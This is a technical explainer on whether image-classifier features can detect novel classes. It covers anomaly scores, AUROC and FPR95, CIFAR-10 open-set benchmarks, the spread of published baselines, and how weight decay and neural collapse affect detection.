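# Do the features a neural network learns separate novel classes from known ones?

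## Classifier features, novel classes and what it means to separate them

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, which comes from the training data. In everyday use, it eventually receives a picture of something that is not on the list. Novel-class detection is the task of noticing when this happens. Many methods use the classifier's own features, the numbers that the network computes on the way from picture to label. These methods assume that unfamiliar objects fall in a different region of feature space from familiar ones.

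Counting freshwater insects illustrates the problem. Ecologists judge a stream's health partly by the insects that live in it, and Thomas Dietterich and colleagues at Oregon State University worked on a system to count them automatically. Someone collects specimens with a net, an apparatus photographs them in the laboratory, and a classifier names the genus or species. The classifier covered 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency (Dietterich, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the world has about 76,000 (Dietterich, *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, 2021). The nets also bring up small rocks, leaves and trash. Without a way to reject unfamiliar inputs, the classifier assigns all of this debris, and any insect it wasn't trained on, to one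 of its 54 classes.

In 2011 a simple estimate put the equal error rate for novel classes at 20%. This means that, at the setting where the two error rates are equal, the system would flag one in five specimens of known classes as new and accept one in five specimens of new classes as known. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable without a solution to this problem, which he still considered unsolved in 2021. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that about 90% of Earth's species are completely unknown, and note that algorithms for identifying species from photographs still typically have no means of detecting categories absent from their training data. *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025), which presents the same benchmark, includes test images of 59 species that are likely new to science.

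### From picture to class score

A neural network classifier works in two stages. An encoder E turns the image x into a list of numbers z:

z = E(x)

The entries of z are the features, also known as the activations of the last layer before the class scores. A small modern network might have 512 of them. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, describe each feature as a detector that responds to some pattern in the image, possibly a complicated one. Next, the network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights wₖ for each class k. The sum is the class's logit:

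ℓₖ = wₖ · z

(Many networks also add a constant for each class.) Finally the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If three classes have logits 10, 2 and 1, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.9995. Training adjusts the encoder and the weights together so that the correct class scores high, and that objective includes no classes outside the list.

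Softmax probabilities cover only the known classes, so they add up to 1 even when the picture shows none of them. They also depend only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level, so logits of 3, −5 and −6 produce exactly the same probabilities as 10, 2 and 1. A high probability is therefore weak evidence that the picture shows a known class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and its predictions had an average probability of 91%.

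### Anomalies, other datasets and held-out classes

Three research problems overlap here, and papers do not always distinguish them. Anomaly detection is the broadest. Dietterich defines an anomaly as a data point that comes from a different process than the normal data. This definition covers failing sensors and unknown diseases as well as new species.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term. Researchers usually test OOD detection with a second dataset. For example, they might train a network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and test it on a mixture of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

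Novel-class detection, or open-set recognition, instead splits the classes of a single dataset into known and novel. For example, a network trains on the digits 1 to 5 and is tested on all ten digits. A common version uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with six classes known and four held out.

The held-out test is usually harder than the two-dataset test. Two datasets tend to differ in ways unrelated to the objects in them, because different people collected the images by different methods, and a detector can use those global differences without learning anything about novelty. It can't do this with held-out classes, because the same methods produced all the images, and the objects are often similar. Dietterich adds that the two-dataset test rarely matches a real use, since a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive a picture of a shirt. Changes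 of lighting or camera are the exception. Researchers still run the two-dataset test, partly because they can download a trained network and evaluate it straight away, whereas holding out classes means training a new one.

That comparison has exceptions, because a second dataset can contain classes that closely resemble the known ones. For example, CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks, and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with more classes, has pickup trucks. Difficulty also varies within a single dataset. A new species of stonefly is harder to tell apart from known stonefly species than a leaf is. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the name "familiarity trap" for the case where a novel category looks so much like a known one that the classifier confuses them with high confidence.

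### Five ways to score an input

A detector computes an anomaly score A(x), which is higher when the input looks less like the known classes, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Many papers flip the sign and report a confidence score. Three common scores use only the output end of the network.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the maximum softmax probability, with a minus sign so that low confidence means a high anomaly score:

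A(x) = −maxₖ p(k | x)

The max logit score skips the conversion to probabilities:

A(x) = −maxₖ ℓₖ

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the largest logit as the score for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, many of which look alike. A dog in a photograph may be familiar while its breed is hard to identify, so the network spreads the probability over several breeds and the softmax score wrongly marks the dog as novel. The largest logit does not shrink just because other logits are also large.

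The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

A(x) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

The general formula includes a temperature, set to 1 here. Because the exponential grows quickly, the largest logit dominates the sum, and energy behaves like a smoothed max logit. With six classes, the two scores differ by at most log 6, about 1.8.

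The three scores are algebraically related, since the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ). Softmax confidence therefore measures how far the top class leads the others, while max logit and energy also depend on how high the logits are. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) favours energy because softmax normalises away the size of the logits. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number have nearly identical softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

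The other two scores measure distance among the features themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each known class, along with one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary around those means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

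A(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The matrix S⁻¹ rescales each direction by its normal variation. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 1 in another. A point 0.5 from the mean scores 5² = 25 if it lies in the first direction, but only 0.5² = 0.25 if it lies in the second. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues' full detector is based mainly on this distance, but it also makes a small change to the input and combines several layers of the network.

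Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the assumption about shape, having found that real features failed a statistical test for it. They store the features of every training image and measure how far away the k-th nearest one lies:

A(x) = distance from z/‖z‖ to its k-th nearest training point

For CIFAR-10, k is 50. A variant averages the distances to all k nearest points. Dividing by ‖z‖, the length of the feature vector, puts every image at the same distance from the origin, so the score reflects the relative strengths of the feature responses and discards their overall strength.

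### Measuring a detector

The standard summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a random novel input gets a higher anomaly score than a random known one.

Suppose three known images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three novel images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The AUROC is the fraction of the nine known-novel pairs in which the novel image scores higher, with ties counted as half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies. The novel images at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all three known images, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

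AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two groups. Changing the novel scores of 0.7 and 0.9 to 7 and 9 leaves it at 0.89. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object to this on practical grounds. An AUROC of 1 guarantees that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, but if the groups almost touch, a slightly wrong threshold can cause many errors. Anyone who deploys a detector has to pick the threshold before seeing the novel inputs.

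The false alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of known inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of novel inputs. Dietterich considers this the measure most relevant to AI safety. Papers usually abbreviate it to FPR95, for false positive rate, but which inputs count as false positives depends on which group the paper calls positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate just described. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat known inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs.

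These quantities can differ greatly. Take the six scores again, but raise the known image at 0.6 to 0.95. (With three images per group, 95% has to mean all of them.) A threshold low enough to catch every novel image flags one of the three known images, while a threshold high enough to accept every known image also accepts all three novel ones, a rate of 100%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between the two without explanation, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that never state their choice. Usage is still split, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) again takes known inputs as positive. AUROC is the same under either choice, because swapping the groups and flipping the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

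The two versions also require different information. Known images are enough to set the threshold that accepts 95% of them, but setting the threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs requires knowing or estimating how novel inputs will score.

### Four meanings of "separate"

The claim that features separate novel classes from known ones can mean at least four things, and a network can satisfy one without satisfying the others. To illustrate, suppose a network has two features and two known classes, mayflies and stoneflies. The features average (10, 0) for mayfly images and (0, 10) for stonefly images. The mayfly logit equals the first feature, and the stonefly logit equals the second.

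The weakest claim is that the features contain enough information for a second classifier, given labelled examples of the novel classes, to learn to tell them from the known ones. Researchers call such a classifier an oracle detector, because in practice nobody has those labels in advance. Suppose the mayfly images form two clumps, at (8, 0) and (12, 0), and a novel species lands between them at (10, 0). It sits on the mayfly mean, and its largest logit is that of an average mayfly. Neither the Mahalanobis distance nor the max logit marks it as novel, yet an oracle detector could learn to pick it out every time. A poor AUROC for one score therefore doesn't prove that the features lack the information.

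A stronger claim is that novel points lie far from the known clusters, which outlier detection has always assumed. Dietterich and Guyer illustrate it with R. A. Fisher's classic measurements of iris flowers. Anyone who knew only the species versicolor and virginica would notice setosa as an outlier, because its petals are much shorter. But petal length could be measured whichever species counted as known. A network learns its features from the known classes alone, and they are not guaranteed to include one that separates a novel class the way petal length separates setosa.

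Novel points may instead activate the features weakly. An image at (1, 1) has a largest logit of only 1, compared with 10 for an average mayfly. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features and not the presence of new ones, concerns this sense of the word. Points with weak activations are often distant too, and (1, 1) is about 9 units from either mean, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. The point (20, 0) is distant, at 10 units from the mayfly mean, but its largest logit is 20, so the max logit score ranks it as more mayfly-like than the average mayfly. Conversely, (1, 0) has a weak activation, but dividing by length moves it onto the average mayfly.

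The strongest claim is that the features separate the novel classes from one another. If a beetle and a caddisfly both land at (1, 1), a detector can reject both correctly and score a perfect AUROC, but the features won't help an ecologist sort the rejected specimens into new species. Dietterich says the field still needs a representation in which the distances between novel points are meaningful.

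## The CIFAR-10 test with six known and four novel classes

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from CIFAR-10, a small dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. It has 6,000 photographs for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, who created the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, set aside 1,000 images of each class for testing and left 5,000 for training.

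Researchers choose six of the ten classes at random as the known classes and train a classifier on their 30,000 training images, leaving out the other four classes. They then use the network to give an anomaly score to each of the 10,000 test images, 6,000 from known classes and 4,000 from novel ones. The AUROC is the fraction of the 24 million known-novel pairs in which the novel image gets the higher anomaly score. Because the result depends on which classes were chosen, they repeat the test with a new draw and a new network, usually until they have five results to average. Five draws cover only a small share of the 210 ways to choose six classes from ten.

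The protocol comes from open-set recognition, which also requires the classifier to label the known images correctly. Neal, Olson and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018). They chose AUROC because nobody knows at training time how common novel images will be, which makes any single threshold arbitrary. Their method used a generative network to alter real training images until the classifier had little confidence in any known class, then trained a second classifier to put such images in an extra class. On CIFAR-10 this scored 0.699, against 0.677 for the max softmax baseline. Both figures had a standard deviation of 0.038 across the five draws, so changing which classes were known typically moved the score more than the new method did.

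### Variants with CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but there are 100 classes with 600 images each. Two common variants of the test, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, use four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as novel. *C2AE* (2019) requires only that the two sets of classes do not overlap, but in practice they often differ more than that. *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns* (2021) and *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022), for example, both use the four vehicle classes as known and animals as novel. CIFAR-100 has exactly 50 animal classes if its five classes of people are counted, so only one such CIFAR+50 split exists, and the 2021 paper therefore gives no standard deviation for it.

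Papers often describe the difficulty of these tests by their "openness". Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, define it as

openness = 1 − √(number of training classes / number of test classes)

This gives 23% for the six-four split, 47% for CIFAR+10 and 73% for CIFAR+50. (A second definition in use gives 13% for the six-four split.) The six-four split is the hardest of the three, although by this measure it should be the easiest. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, obtained a max logit AUROC of 0.936 on the six-four split, 0.979 on CIFAR+10 and 0.965 on CIFAR+50. Difficulty evidently depends more on the kind of novel classes than on how many there are.

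A third variant trains on all of CIFAR-100 and treats all of CIFAR-10 as novel. Although this test uses two datasets, both are subsets of one larger collection of tiny images, so a detector can't rely on differences in collection method. Vaze and colleagues scored 0.777 here with a network they trained and 0.832 with a stronger one that others had trained. Oddly, both networks did worse at detecting pure random noise, scoring 0.735 and 0.789. This suggested to them that detecting new categories and detecting other changes in the input may need different solutions.

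### The spread of published baselines

Classifiers with no special training for novelty have scored very differently on the six-four split. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, Fern and Dietterich, 2022) reports 0.776 with max logit and a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network. Dietterich and Guyer obtained 0.883 with max logit and a DenseNet-100, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports 0.925 with a ResNet-18.

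| Source | Network | Max softmax | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neal and colleagues | VGG32 | 0.677 | – |
| Garrepalli and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 0.734 | 0.776 |
| Dietterich and Guyer | DenseNet-100 | 0.878 | 0.883 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
| Vaze and colleagues | VGG32 | 0.901 | 0.936 |

The random choice of classes probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.776 and 0.883, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Garrepalli and colleagues report an interval of ±0.026. Dietterich and Guyer report a standard deviation of ±0.035, which for five draws corresponds to an interval of about ±0.04.

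Architecture is a weak explanation too, since a ResNet-18 is a smaller member of the ResNet-34's family and scored far higher. The training recipe looks more important. Garrepalli and colleagues trained on only 60% of the images of known classes, because they needed the rest for testing and for their oracle detectors. They appear to have done without data augmentation, the practice of adding cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the training images. Their networks classified about 86% of known images correctly, while Wang and colleagues' network managed 97%. (The features themselves were more informative than the score suggests, as an oracle detector reached 0.905 on them.)

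The best evidence for the recipe comes from the two table rows that use the same network, VGG32, a small network with nine convolutional layers. According to Vaze and colleagues, the public code behind the 0.677 baseline trained it for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. They trained it for 600, with stronger augmentation and a better learning-rate schedule, and the max softmax score rose to 0.901. Switching to max logit added another 0.035. They also retrained Neal and colleagues' counterfactual method with the better recipe. It improved from 0.699 to 0.872 but scored below the plain classifier it had originally beaten.

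The old baseline had made several new methods look better than they were. Zhou and colleagues, for example, reported 0.891 for their method in a table that still listed 0.677 for the plain softmax classifier. A published method's score also varies between tables. The method in *C2AE* scores 0.711 on the six-four split in Zhou and colleagues' comparison and 0.895 in Vaze and colleagues'.

More elaborate methods have scored somewhat higher than 0.936. OpenHybrid, a 2020 method that fits a probability density to the features while training the classifier, has a reported score of 0.950, though Vaze and colleagues got a much lower score when they trained it for a tenth as long. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison, outlier exposure, which adds training images from outside the known classes, raised max logit's score to 0.963.

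### Accuracy on known classes and detection of novel ones

If better training improves detection this much, detection may depend mostly on accuracy on the known classes. But a network that fits its known classes very closely could also lose information that would help it detect novel ones. Vaze and colleagues tested this with the standard way of training a classifier and two versions of a method that learns a reference point for what each class is not. Across five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

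That figure probably overstates the link, because the datasets differ in difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and novel digits are easy to detect, whereas both tasks are hard on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. These differences would produce a correlation even if accuracy made no difference to detection within any one dataset.

Other experiments in the same paper avoid this problem. On Tiny-ImageNet alone, successive improvements to the recipe raised accuracy from 64% to 85% and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84, and the correlation between the two was 0.93. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the correlation across networks from several families was 0.88 for novel classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

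Their explanation is based on calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its chance of being right. In theory, a classifier that minimises the standard training loss on unlimited data is perfectly calibrated. A classifier with fewer errors should therefore be better calibrated, and have low confidence only on images it is likely to get wrong. If novel images resemble these, it will have low confidence on them too. The last step is an assumption, because calibration on known classes guarantees nothing about images from other classes.

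Wang and colleagues later compared several training methods and found that more accurate networks detected novelty better on small datasets but worse on large ones. This doesn't overturn the result for ResNets, because they compared only a handful of methods and some used extra outlier images. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, followed the trend only when they trained a simple linear classifier on its features.

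Their experiment with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, is a clearer counterexample. In a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, mixup raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the average max logit AUROC against six other datasets fell from 0.944 to 0.866. On the six-four split, accuracy and AUROC both rose slightly. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to AUROC when a training method changes the size of the logits, though it is useful when other aspects of training stay the same. Vaze and colleagues also found the trend less clear at very high accuracy, which the best CIFAR-10 classifiers now reach.

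### What an AUROC of 0.88 means in use

An AUROC of 0.88 sounds high, but a detector with that score makes many errors. Suppose that the anomaly scores of known and novel images both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means lie d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random novel score and a random known one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

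AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.88 gives d = 1.66. To catch 95% of novel images, the threshold has to sit 1.645 standard deviations below the novel mean, which is almost exactly the mean of the known scores. The detector therefore flags about 49% of known images.

Suppose one image in a hundred is novel. Out of 10,000 images, the detector flags 95 of the 100 novel ones and about 4,900 known ones, so roughly one flagged image in fifty is novel.

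A threshold halfway between the two means does better on known images, but then both error rates are about 20%. Dietterich judged the freshwater insect classifier unusable at the same equal error rate.

Under the same assumptions, Garrepalli and colleagues' AUROC of 0.776 corresponds to a false alarm rate of 72% at 95% detection, and Vaze and colleagues' 0.936 corresponds to 31%. A 5% rate would require an AUROC of 0.99. These percentages are only rough guides to a particular detector's performance, because real scores may not follow normal curves.

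### Weaknesses of the test

One limitation is that the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a detector can work on them without dealing with the fine detail that separates, for example, two species of insect. A less obvious problem is that a draw can be easy or hard depending on how it divides CIFAR-10's six animals and four vehicles. If cats are known and dogs are novel, the detector has to distinguish two similar animals with similar backgrounds. Cat and dog are split between known and novel in 112 of the 210 possible draws, and automobile and truck are also split in 112.

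Only one possible draw makes all six animals known and all four vehicles novel. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses this draw for all of its CIFAR-10 experiments. High scores on CIFAR+10, where the known classes are usually vehicles and the novel ones animals, suggest that this draw is comparatively easy. A score on it is not comparable with an average over random draws, even though both use six known and four novel classes.

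With so few classes, it can also be unclear what should count as novel. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats that is then shown a poodle. The poodle is novel if the classes are breeds, but not if they are dogs and cats. Two training classes don't show which is meant, and six very different ones can leave the same ambiguity. A network might tell ships from horses by background colour, and a detector built on it could then respond to backgrounds and still score well.

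The protocol also sets aside no extra novel classes for tuning. If researchers choose the training length, augmentation strength and detector settings that give the best AUROC on the test images, they use information about the novel classes that a real user would not have. Vaze and colleagues avoided this by tuning on a held-out 20% of the known training images. They also excluded from their comparison a method that used real novel images to select its final model. Tuning on the test images is most tempting when a detector's performance depends heavily on its settings. ReAct, for instance, cuts off unusually large activations at a chosen level, and Wang and colleagues found that the best level differed from one set of novel images to another.

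### Larger tests of semantic novelty

To address some of these faults, Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which has more classes and grades the novel ones by their similarity to the known ones. For ImageNet, the known classes are the standard 1,000. The novel classes come from a larger version of the dataset, which arranges its categories in a tree (an elephant is a mammal, and a mammal is a vertebrate). The researchers counted the steps in the tree between each candidate and the known classes, then picked 1,000 distant classes as an easy set and 1,000 close ones as a hard set.

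The other three parts cover birds, cars and aircraft. The classes in each are all variants of one kind of thing, so it's clearer what makes a class new. The bird dataset labels every photograph for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and the hard novel species are those that share the most attributes with a known species. For aircraft, a hard novel class is a different variant from a known family. The car part is less satisfactory because the researchers had to judge similarity from model names, which don't always reflect how the cars look.

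Wang and colleagues ran max logit on all four parts with a ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Known classes | Easy novel classes | Hard novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Birds | 100 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Cars | 98 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Similarity affected AUROC much more than the number of novel classes did. On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues found that AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the hard set than on the easy one, but only about 0.6 points lower with 10,000 randomly chosen novel classes than with 1,000. Outlier exposure also lost its lead over other methods on most of these datasets.

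Each part of the benchmark has one fixed set of known classes, which makes papers easier to compare but doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice. For the birds, the researchers tried a million random combinations and kept the one with the hardest novel classes, so the score is for a deliberately difficult case. Even so, the results on hard classes are a useful corrective to the CIFAR-10 scores. At an AUROC of 0.75, the figure for ImageNet's hard set, a detector that catches 95% of novel images would also flag 76% of known images as novel, according to the normal-curve calculation.

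## Why training on known classes can erase what marks a novel one

A classifier learns features that tell the known classes apart, so training does not favor keeping information that would only help with classes it has never seen. Novelty detectors built on classifiers make many mistakes, but this argument suggests they should make even more. In 2021 Dietterich wrote that using a classifier's output to detect novelty "should not work", yet "it works fairly well".

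### The argument and its premises

Garrepalli and colleagues compare the information in an image with the information needed to name its class. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits, while naming one of k equally likely classes takes log₂ k bits, or about 2.6 bits for six classes. They expect a classifier to remove irrelevant information until only enough remains to name the class.

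This assumes that training rewards only what tells the known classes apart, which is true of the standard loss because it depends on the image only through the logits. But a network may need far more evidence to predict the class label than the 2.6 bits the label contains. Cats, deer and frogs appear at many angles and against many backgrounds, so overlapping cues such as fur, ears and legs help the network tell them apart. Even after the network labels every training image correctly, another cue can lower the loss by raising the correct logit.

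A second assumption is that a novel class differs from the known ones in some property that doesn't help tell the known ones apart. Whether this holds depends on the classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently mislabel an airplane if the airplane shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. A network trained on more known classes has to learn more distinctions, so it is more likely that one of them also separates the novel class from the known ones.

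The argument also depends on the network discarding whatever training doesn't reward, but the loss function doesn't require this. A list of 512 features can hold much more than 2.6 bits, and the loss function doesn't penalise the extra information. So the argument shows only that the features need not keep the marks of a novel class. Whether they lose those marks depends on how training affects information that doesn't help reduce the loss.

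### An example with two properties

Suppose that insect images have only two properties, a and b. Mayflies have a = 1 and stoneflies have a = −1. The property b measures an orange stripe that no known species has, so b = 0 in every training image. The network has a single feature,

z = u·a + v·b

with z as the mayfly logit and −z as the stonefly logit. Both weights, u and v, start at small random values.

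Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss L changes with that weight. For v this is

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂z) · b = 0

because b is always 0. Training might raise u to 3, which puts the mayflies at z = 3 and the stoneflies at z = −3, but the loss never changes v.

Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage overfitting. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies v by (1 − ηλ). No gradient counteracts this, so v eventually gets close to 0. A novel insect with a = 1 and b = 5 then gets z = 3, the same value as the mayflies, and neither a score computed from z nor an oracle detector can detect it.

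Without weight decay, v keeps its random starting value, so b still affects z. If v = 0.4, the novel insect has z = 5, and if v = −0.4, it has z = 1. Both points are two units from the mayflies, so a distance score flags them. The max logit score flags only the second, because the first point's logit of 5 is higher than a mayfly's.

How much of v remains after training depends heavily on the training settings. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained networks on small images for 350 epochs in batches of 128. They used a decay strength of 0.0005, cut the learning rate tenfold twice, and set momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, to 0.9. Applied to the 30,000 training images of the six-four split, with a starting learning rate of 0.1, these settings would shrink v to less than a millionth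 of its original value. With a starting rate of 0.001, 86% of v would remain.

If b instead varies among the known insects but has nothing to do with their class, it adds noise to the logits, so the gradient itself pushes v towards 0. This push weakens once the network fits its training data, because the gradients shrink along with the loss. Dietterich raised the possibility that detection works only because large networks are "getting lucky" and reach a low loss before they have discarded everything irrelevant.

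Leftover weights are therefore one possible explanation for the puzzle. Real networks probably keep more of them than the example suggests, because they use the same weights for many purposes. If a filter that responds to stripes also helps to identify a known insect, the loss keeps weight decay from removing it. But leftovers from the random start can't be the whole explanation, since longer training should remove more of them, and Vaze and colleagues improved detection with a recipe that included much longer training. Dietterich said in 2021 that there was no theory of why better classifiers make simple detectors work better.

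The example also shows that detection can succeed after the network has lost b completely. A novel insect with a = 0.2 and b = 5 gets z = 0.6, well short of the mayflies, so both distance and max logit flag it. Detection fails when a novel input matches a known class in every property the network uses.

### A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks

Li and colleagues produced such a case with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. Then they showed it dogs. On a plot of the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

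Cats were the only animals in the training set, so the network could identify a cat by any sign of an animal and did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. This is an example of feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Some researchers try to prevent it by building networks that preserve distances between inputs.

A network can mistake a novel class for a known one even when the two don't look alike to people. In another of their demonstrations, a small network trained only on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* also reports feature collapse in networks trained with Logit Normalization, a method that fixes the magnitude of the logit vector during training to limit overconfidence. Adding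 a loss term that accounts for distances between features improved these networks' out-of-distribution detection.

Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained only on known classes are unsuited to detecting novel ones, and that a better score can't fix this. Their three-class network is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because they built it to illustrate the problem, with a single novel class and a known class very similar to it. In the six-four test, the known classes always include at least two animals, which makes the network more likely to learn details, and well-trained plain classifiers do much better there. A two-dimensional plot can also hide differences in the other 510 directions, and a poor AUROC for one score doesn't prove that the features lack the information.

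### Neural collapse

Training also draws the features of each known class closer together. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse. They studied it in what they call the terminal phase, when training continues after the network already labels essentially all of its training images correctly. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, with weight decay but no data augmentation.

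Let μₖ be the mean feature vector of class k, μ the average of these means, and mₖ = μₖ − μ the position of class k relative to the centre. With C classes of equal size, the networks moved towards four properties:

- The variation within each class shrinks to zero, so all training images of a class have nearly the same features.
- The class means spread out evenly. All the vectors mₖ have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). For six classes this is −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees, which is the widest that six vectors can all keep from one another.
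- The weights of the last layer line up with the class means, so wₖ is a multiple of mₖ, with the same multiple for every class.
- The network chooses whichever class has the nearest mean.

The evenly spread means form a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Real networks only approach this arrangement. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of it appear before the terminal phase begins and then strengthen gradually.

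Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on test images and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs both improved while collapse progressed. But they measured collapse on training images, and its four properties don't determine where the network will map a novel image.

### From six classes to five directions

Neural collapse does determine which parts of a novel image's features can affect its logits. Because μ is the average of the six class means, the six vectors mₖ add up to zero. Any five of them determine the sixth, so they span only five dimensions. The weight vectors are multiples of the mₖ, so they lie in the same five-dimensional space.

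Now split the features of any image into two parts,

z − μ = s + r

where s lies within the five directions and r is at right angles to all of them. Then wₖ · r = 0 for every class, and the logit is

ℓₖ = wₖ · μ + wₖ · s

(plus a constant in networks that have one). The logits don't depend on r. In a network with 512 features, an image's features can therefore move in 507 directions without changing its max softmax, max logit or energy score.

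Weight decay leads to the same result even if collapse is far from complete. For a single training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to wₖ is (pₖ − yₖ)z, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The pₖ add up to 1 and so do the yₖ, so the six gradients add up to zero. The loss therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, just as it never changed v in the insect example, and weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero. Six vectors that add up to zero span at most five directions. The decay is never quite complete, so "about five" is more accurate.

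Suppose a novel dog has the same s as an average cat. It then gets the same logits as that cat, however large its r is, so every score based on logits misses it. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use all 512 features, so they could still detect the dog from its r. Known images vary little in r, so even a small r can produce a large Mahalanobis distance. But this works only if the encoder gives the dog an unusual r, which it can't do if earlier layers have discarded the information that distinguishes the dog from a cat.

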